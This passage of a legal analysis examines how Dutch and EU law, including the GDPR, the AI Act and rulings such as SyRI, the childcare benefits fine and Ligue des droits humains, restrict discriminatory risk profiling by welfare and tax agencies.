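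No prominent court ruling since 2020 has adopted the reasoning of paragraph 6.24. The closest parallel is *Ligue des droits humains* (2022), in which the Court of Justice of the European Union held that authorities may not use self-learning systems to screen air passengers' data. One reason was that passengers might be unable to understand why an opaque program had flagged them, and so could not challenge the result as discriminatory. The court based this conclusion on EU law, including a directive that expressly forbids discriminatory screening, and did not rely on the Dutch judgment.

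Dutch courts have since treated profiling mostly as discrimination in its own right. The NJCM, which had led the SyRI case, was also among the organisations that brought *Amnesty Netherlands c.s. v The State of the Netherlands* (2023), in which The Hague Court of Appeal forbade border police to use ethnicity when choosing whom to stop. The Overijssel court also treated profiling as discrimination in the student grant case. In both cases, unlike in the SyRI case, the government had already disclosed or admitted how the selection worked.

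## Data protection law: discrimination as unlawful processing

The court that stopped SyRI used data protection principles to interpret the right to private life. Data protection authorities apply those principles directly, and they can investigate an agency, order it to change a system and fine it. Several rules in the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restrict discriminatory profiling, though it contains no general ban on discrimination. Some of these rules apply to any use of personal data, but others apply only to certain decisions and may not cover a risk score that just leads an official to check someone.

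### Fairness

Article 5 of the GDPR requires organisations to process personal data lawfully, fairly and transparently, but does not define "fairly". The Dutch data protection authority takes the word to mean, among other things, that processing must respect fundamental rights, including the ban on discrimination in the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. Under this interpretation, the test from equality law also applies in data protection law, and processing that makes an unjustified distinction between people is unfair.

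The principle applies to all processing of personal data, whatever an official does afterwards, so it covers a score that only triggers a check. It also covers profiles that involve no machine learning. In November 2024 the authority found the student grant profile discriminatory and therefore unlawful, although its criteria included neither nationality nor ethnic origin.

The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Toelichting op het verzoek om een plan te maken* (2025), an annex to a letter to the tax authority, states that agencies must support every selection criterion with validated statistics, scientific research or the law itself, and that experience is not enough. They must also show that the profile finds more breaches than random checks alone would. Comparing a tax return with figures from employers or banks normally passes. Selecting returns above a certain amount may pass if statistics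 show that larger amounts carry more risk, and the same condition would apply to a rule like Toeslagen's "high benefit, high risk".

### The reasoning in the childcare case

The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Besluit tot boeteoplegging* (2021), the decision to fine the tax authority over childcare benefits, considers lawfulness before fairness. A public body may use personal data that it needs for its public task. The regulator treats data as needed only if the intrusion is in proportion to the purpose and no less intrusive method is reasonably available.

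Keeping Dutch citizens' second nationalities was unlawful because Toeslagen did not need them to decide who qualified. The Dutch/non-Dutch indicator was unlawful because Toeslagen could have used a less intrusive one that also took account of registration and residence status. The regulator could reach these conclusions without knowing how many foreigners the model had selected.

The authority judged fairness by much the same test as equality law, and it counted a higher chance of a manual check as a disadvantage. It was stricter about the searches for all Ghanaian and all Bulgarian applicants, because it treated distinctions aimed at one nationality as suspect. Only very weighty reasons could justify such distinctions, and Toeslagen had none.

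*Dutch DPA fines tax authority 2.75M euros*, a report by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, quotes the regulator's summary that the processing was "unlawful, discriminatory and therefore improper". "Improper" translates *onbehoorlijk*, the opposite of the word for "fair" in the Dutch text of the GDPR. IAPP applies the phrase to the data on dual nationality, but in its decision the regulator calls only the risk indicator and the fraud searches discriminatory, not the storage of second nationalities.

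Formally, the authority imposed the fines for unlawful processing and treated discrimination as an aggravating factor. This moved two of the three fines into a higher band and added €500,000, less than a fifth of the total. The authority also stressed that parents depended on the benefit and could not refuse to provide their data, and that it had advised the government in 2012 to stop recording second nationalities.

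### What a regulator can do that a parent cannot

An individual parent could hardly have brought this case. The regulator opened its inquiry on its own initiative after a tip in April 2017. It demanded records of Toeslagen's fraud searches and found 213 between May 2018 and February 2019, all of which had requested nationality. It did not have to identify a victim, produce statistics on who was checked, or prove that the indicator had changed the outcome for any particular family. It could also act against the mere storage of data.

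A parent would first have had to discover that the indicator existed, which was difficult when the tax authority had given even the regulator false information. She would then have had to show how it affected her file. The GDPR lets people claim damages, but they must prove that they suffered harm and that the violation caused it.

Enforcement by the regulator has drawbacks too. More than four years passed between the tip and the fine, and the authority could punish only conduct since 2016, when it gained the power to impose such fines. One part of the state paid the fine to another, and parents received none of it. The minister accepted all the findings, so no court has reviewed the authority's reasoning.

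### Facts that reveal other facts

Article 9 of the GDPR forbids processing special-category data, such as data revealing ethnic origin, religion, health or sexual orientation, unless an exception applies. The ban applies to the use of the data, whatever decision follows, so it also covers a score that only leads to a human check. Nationality is not a special category, so the childcare case was decided on necessity and fairness instead.

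In case C-184/20, decided in August 2022, the Court of Justice of the European Union held that publishing the name of a person's spouse or partner online was processing of special-category data, because readers could deduce the person's sexual orientation from it. The head of a publicly funded organisation in Lithuania had refused to submit a declaration of interests that would have named his spouse or partner and that an ethics commission would have put online.

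Later rulings went further. In a 2023 case about Meta, the court held that the rules on sensitive data apply whether or not the organisation wants the sensitive information, and whether or not the information is correct. In 2024 it treated orders from an online pharmacy as health data, even though customers may buy medicines for somebody else.

In welfare cases, this case law could turn many proxies into special-category data. A duty to take a civic integration course, which SyRI could use as data, suggests a migration background, and so do some of Rotterdam's language variables. An agency using such data would need an exception, such as a law that serves a substantial public interest and contains safeguards. A claimant could object without figures on selection rates.

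Taken literally, however, the principle would cover too much. Most surnames give some indication of ethnic origin, and an agency cannot pay benefits without names. In the Lithuanian case, the partner's name supported a conclusion about one identifiable person, while a postcode only makes a particular ethnic origin more or less likely. If 60% of a district's residents have a migration background, inferring it from the postcode would be wrong for the other 40%. The court has not said how strong the link between the data and the sensitive characteristic must be.

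In its 2020 childcare decision, the Dutch regulator did not find racial discrimination, partly for lack of evidence that Toeslagen had intended or could have foreseen it. After these rulings, intention no longer matters for deciding whether data are sensitive, so a regulator looking at the same files today might conclude that Toeslagen had processed data on ethnic origin.

### Impact assessments

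An organisation must write a data protection impact assessment before starting any processing likely to pose a high risk to people. The assessment must describe the processing, explain why it is necessary, and set out the risks to people's rights and the measures to address those risks. The GDPR requires an assessment when an organisation systematically and extensively evaluates people by automated means and bases decisions with significant effects on the results. The decisions need not be based solely on automated processing, so the duty applies even when an official is involved. The Dutch data protection authority's list of processing that always requires an assessment includes large-scale processing to combat fraud.

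Agencies have often ignored the requirement. In March 2025 the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens asked the tax authority about the tools it used to select tax returns and taxpayers for extra attention. There were more than 100, the oldest from the mid-1990s.

| Finding | Share of the tools |
|---|---|
| Selection criteria came from general experience | 40% |
| Selection criteria came from statistical analysis | Under 10% |
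| Nobody had recorded where the criteria came from | Almost 15% |
| The tool used protected characteristics such as age, sex or nationality | Over 20% |
| Staff had done a data protection impact assessment | Under 10% |
| Staff had done the government's human rights assessment for algorithms | None |

Staff had tested very few of the tools for bias. The tools select taxpayers rather than benefit recipients, and some characteristics, such as age, may matter under tax law. But these findings came nearly four years after the same organisation was fined for discrimination. The tax authority's fraud blacklist, FSV, had a similar weakness. According to the European Data Protection Board's summary, *Tax Administration fined for fraud ‘black list’*, the tax authority did not involve its internal privacy supervisor early when it created the list.

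An assessment can force an agency to look at its own criteria. It offers less protection than an outside check, because the agency writes it, does not have to publish it, and must consult the regulator only if it concludes that a high risk remains.

### When a score counts as a decision

Article 22 protects people from decisions that a computer makes alone, for example by profiling them, if those decisions have legal or similarly significant effects on them. Agencies that leave the decision to an official have therefore argued that the article does not apply to them. National law can also make exceptions if it contains suitable safeguards.

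In December 2023 the Court of Justice made it harder to argue that calculating a score is not an automated decision. A lender had refused a German woman a loan after receiving her score from the credit agency SCHUFA. SCHUFA said that it only calculated scores and that lenders made the decisions. The court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise neither company would have been answerable, since SCHUFA would have made no decision and the lender would not have known how the score was calculated.

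A benefits office can work in much the same way. In Rotterdam, for example, the score largely determined whom the city investigated. But the immediate result was a check, not a refusal, and a check might not affect people significantly enough to count as automated decision-making. In March 2024 the Dutch government's lawyer advised that automated risk selection probably did count. The finance ministry then consulted the regulator, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, which replied that October in *Advies artikel 22 AVG en geautomatiseerde selectie-instrumenten* (2024). The regulator distinguished several situations, which it later summarised for the tax authority.

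| Situation | Does Article 22 apply? |
|---|---|
| An official properly reviews a selected tax return before deciding | No, because a person makes the decision |
| Selection costs someone extra time or leads to a light routine check | Normally not, because the effect is too small |
| A computer accepts a return as filed, without profiling | Yes, but Dutch law permits this with suitable safeguards |
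| An agency automatically stores or shares risk profiles for other purposes | Usually yes, and the Dutch exception does not cover profiling |

The human review has to be meaningful. Digital Government's *Practical guidelines for algorithmic decision-making* (2025) announced the regulator's guidance on this, and the regulator's letter to the tax authority lists the main conditions. The official must have all the relevant information, understand in outline how the tool selects cases, and have the time and authority to disagree with it. Michigan's investigators would not have met these conditions, because they applied the same logic trees as the computer. Britain hides from caseworkers whether a referral came from the model or a random draw. This practice could meet the conditions, since an official can understand how a tool works in general without knowing why it selected a particular file.

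The regulator also warned that small effects can add up. It gave the example of a set of rules that might select, year after year, chronically ill or disabled people with low incomes and large deductions for care costs. A 2023 case before an Amsterdam appeal court gives this example some support. The tax authority's system had selected a woman's return because of an earlier correction and because her care and transport costs were high for her income.

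The regulator's examples come from tax, but a check can have worse consequences for someone on benefits. A taxpayer who has to send in a receipt loses an hour or so, but a benefit recipient may have an inspector in her home or have to wait for her rent money. If a score automatically holds back a payment, the case for applying Article 22 is much stronger, even if an official reviews the file a few days later. The Court of Justice has not yet ruled on a welfare score.

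Article 22 also sets a higher threshold than equality law. The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights treats selection for a check as a disadvantage in itself, while the data protection authority does not normally consider a greater chance of being caught in an error to be a significant effect. A check can therefore be discriminatory without being an automated decision, so the data protection authority requires agencies to investigate and address the risk of discrimination before using any automated selection, and to look for discrimination periodically afterwards.

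In December 2025 the tax authority sent the regulator, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, a plan for reviewing its tools. In February the regulator's *Beoordeling Plan van Aanpak* (2026) confirmed that the plan had arrived on time and considered it detailed enough for work to begin. The tax authority is to test all the tools and change them where necessary.

### Air passengers and benefit recipients

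The Court of Justice set stricter limits on profiling in case C-817/19, *Ligue des droits humains*, in June 2022. An EU directive requires airlines to send passenger records to national units, which compare them with police databases and "pre-determined criteria" to find possible terrorists and serious criminals. A Belgian human rights group challenged the Belgian law implementing the directive. The court upheld the directive but interpreted it narrowly.

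The directive forbids criteria based on ethnic origin, religion and similar characteristics. The court held that the ban also covers neutral criteria that put people with such a characteristic at a particular disadvantage. The criteria must include facts that count both for and against a passenger. An official must review every match individually, and the court noted that in 2018 and 2019 reviewers had found at least five out of six matches to be wrong.

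The court excluded self-learning systems mainly because of the word "pre-determined". If a system can change its own criteria or their weights without human intervention, nobody has determined them in advance. No EU directive contains a similar rule for welfare, so this part of the ruling does not apply there directly. The court's concern that people could not contest an opaque match does apply, because it comes from the right to an effective remedy in the EU Charter, which national authorities must respect when they apply EU law, including the GDPR.

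Even if the ban carried over, it would affect few of the known welfare systems. Caf freezes its model after training, DUO's profile involved no learning, and Rotterdam's staff decided when to retrain theirs. The Dutch regulator described Toeslagen's model as self-learning, but staff trained each new version. The requirement to include favourable facts would have more effect. SyRI, as the State described it, added points for suspicious facts and had no apparent way of subtracting any.

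The ruling on indirect discrimination is the most useful part for welfare. The court accepted mass screening because it served to prevent terrorism and serious crime. It would be odd if EU law gave agencies more freedom to discriminate when they pursue less serious matters, such as undeclared summer jobs.

### Testing for bias with data the law restricts

All of these rules give agencies a reason to find out whether their scores are biased. The preamble to the GDPR recommends statistical measures to prevent profiling from having discriminatory effects. An agency can already test for bias by sex, age or nationality, since none of these is special-category data. Testing is harder for ethnic origin, religion, disability and sexual orientation, which are special-category data. According to *Onderzoeksrapport Algoritmes en Discriminatie*, computer scientists have developed many ways of measuring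 unequal treatment over the past decade, but these methods are of little use for a characteristic that nobody is allowed to record.

*Using sensitive data to prevent discrimination by artificial intelligence* (van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2022) concluded that the GDPR prohibits organisations in many circumstances from using sensitive data to test for discrimination, and set out the arguments for and against a new exception. An exception would let organisations discover unintended discrimination. But it would also lead them to store sensitive data about large numbers of people, which could be stolen or misused, and it would not guarantee that anyone corrected the bias. The childcare affair supports the concern about misuse, since Toeslagen kept second nationalities that it did not need and its staff then used them to look for fraud.

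The Staatscommissie tegen Discriminatie en Racisme would rely on people's consent, and European Commission guidelines also recommend voluntary participation. But under the GDPR, consent must be freely given, and a parent may not feel free to refuse the office that pays for her childcare, so agencies would have to keep the survey clearly separate from the benefit.

The public service agencies in the NPD ask whether the GDPR currently provides enough of a basis for using special-category data in research on discrimination. The regulator, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, had planned to answer this by the end of 2025 but later promised guidance for 2026.

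The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, contains an exception for bias testing. It originally allowed only providers, meaning those who develop a system or have it developed, to use special-category data to detect and correct bias in high-risk systems. They may do so only if it is strictly necessary and other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not work. They must also restrict access to the data, keep them from other parties and delete them once they have corrected the bias. The Digital Omnibus, the 2026 amendment to the Act, extended the exception to organisations that use AI systems and to systems that are not high-risk, but kept the strict necessity requirement. An agency can therefore use the exception for a model it bought, but still not for a profile too simple to count as AI.

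Dutch statistical bodies offer a way round the problem, as the national statistics office did for the student grant checks. The GDPR allows the use of special-category data for statistics if the law provides safeguards. In 2025 the Netherlands Bureau for Economic Policy Analysis published the *Selectiviteitsscan* ("selectivity scan"), a general method for testing algorithms in this way without the agency learning anyone's ethnic origin. Six Dijkstra and Kathmann propose in their bill *Kaderwet toetsing algoritmen*, published for consultation, that all government risk-profiling algorithms undergo both a qualitative and a quantitative test. Unlike the state commission, they see risk profiling as a way to keep social provisions effective and affordable.

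This seems the best available compromise. It can measure a disparity but does not give the agency the individual data it might need to correct a model. Amsterdam could reweight its training cases only because it held each applicant's nationality, and it could not have done the same with ethnic origin. The statistics office also classifies people by birthplace, so it would miss discrimination against black Dutch citizens whose parents were born in the Netherlands.

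Agencies can also learn something without any sensitive data, because random checks show whether a criterion predicts errors at all.

### The AI Act

The EU AI Act classes AI systems as high-risk if public authorities use them to evaluate people's eligibility for essential benefits, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim those benefits. An agency might argue that a score used only to select files for checking does none of these things. The Act exempts some systems that merely prepare a human assessment, but not if they profile people, as a risk score does. Most trained fraud models used for benefits are probably high-risk, but a court may have to settle the point.

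Developers of high-risk systems must examine their data for bias, document how the system works and make human oversight possible. A public agency using one must assess its effects on fundamental rights and register its use in an EU database. It must also tell people that the system helps make decisions about them, which would help recipients who now do not know they were profiled.

These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus postponed them to 2 December 2027 (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). The Act gives public authorities until August 2030 to bring systems they were already using into compliance. A ban on certain kinds of social scoring has applied since February 2025. The European Commission's guidelines on the ban give the example of a welfare agency that estimates fraud risk from facts with no apparent connection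 to fraud, such as a spouse's nationality. The guidelines add that an agency may use lawfully collected data that are relevant to the benefit.

Simple profiles fall outside the AI Act, which defines an AI system as one that infers from its input how to produce an output. Its preamble excludes systems that only carry out rules written by people. DUO's profile gave students points from a table, so it would probably not count as AI, although its effects were as unequal as those of any trained model described so far. In the Dutch regulator's survey of the tax authority, only a few of the tools had used machine learning to set their criteria or weights, so most may be outside the Act. The status of a logistic regression such as Caf's is also open to dispute, because the Commission's guidelines exclude some uses of that method.

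Government bodies also have an incentive to rate their AI systems as low-risk. The Staatscommissie tegen Discriminatie en Racisme cites a 2024 finding by the Dutch court of audit that these bodies assess the risk themselves and have fewer obligations if they rate it low. The GDPR is harder to avoid because its fairness rule applies to points tables as well as neural networks.

### Harm to groups

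Critics object that data protection law deals with individuals, while profiling works on groups. Taylor, Floridi and van der Sloot's collection *Group Privacy* (2017) examines how analysts are often interested only in the category they have put a person in, not in the person herself. In *A Relational Theory of Data Governance* (2021), the legal scholar Salomé Viljoen argues that one person's data are valuable largely because they reveal things about similar people, so control over one's own data offers little protection.

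Caf derives its model's weights from a sample of 12,000 households but applies them to every recipient. If a woman persuaded Caf to remove her file from the training data, the weights would barely change, and the model would still score her using patterns from other families' files. She can correct a mistake in her own file, but she has no individual right that would make Caf reconsider how many points poor families get.

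This criticism applies more to individuals' rights than to regulators' powers. The Dutch authority could condemn the use of nationality without a complainant, and it estimated that the violations had probably affected hundreds of thousands of people. It also asks agencies to look for groups that their rules repeatedly select. Alessandro Mantelero, a law professor, proposed in 2016 that data protection authorities should represent such collective interests, and the childcare case came fairly close to that.

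The stigma that the SyRI claimants complained of is harder for the law to address. The GDPR protects people whose personal data an organisation processes, and anonymous statistics about a district are not personal data. If a city announced that one neighbourhood had the most suspected welfare fraud, a resident would probably have no claim under the GDPR, even if employers and landlords became suspicious of her because of her address.
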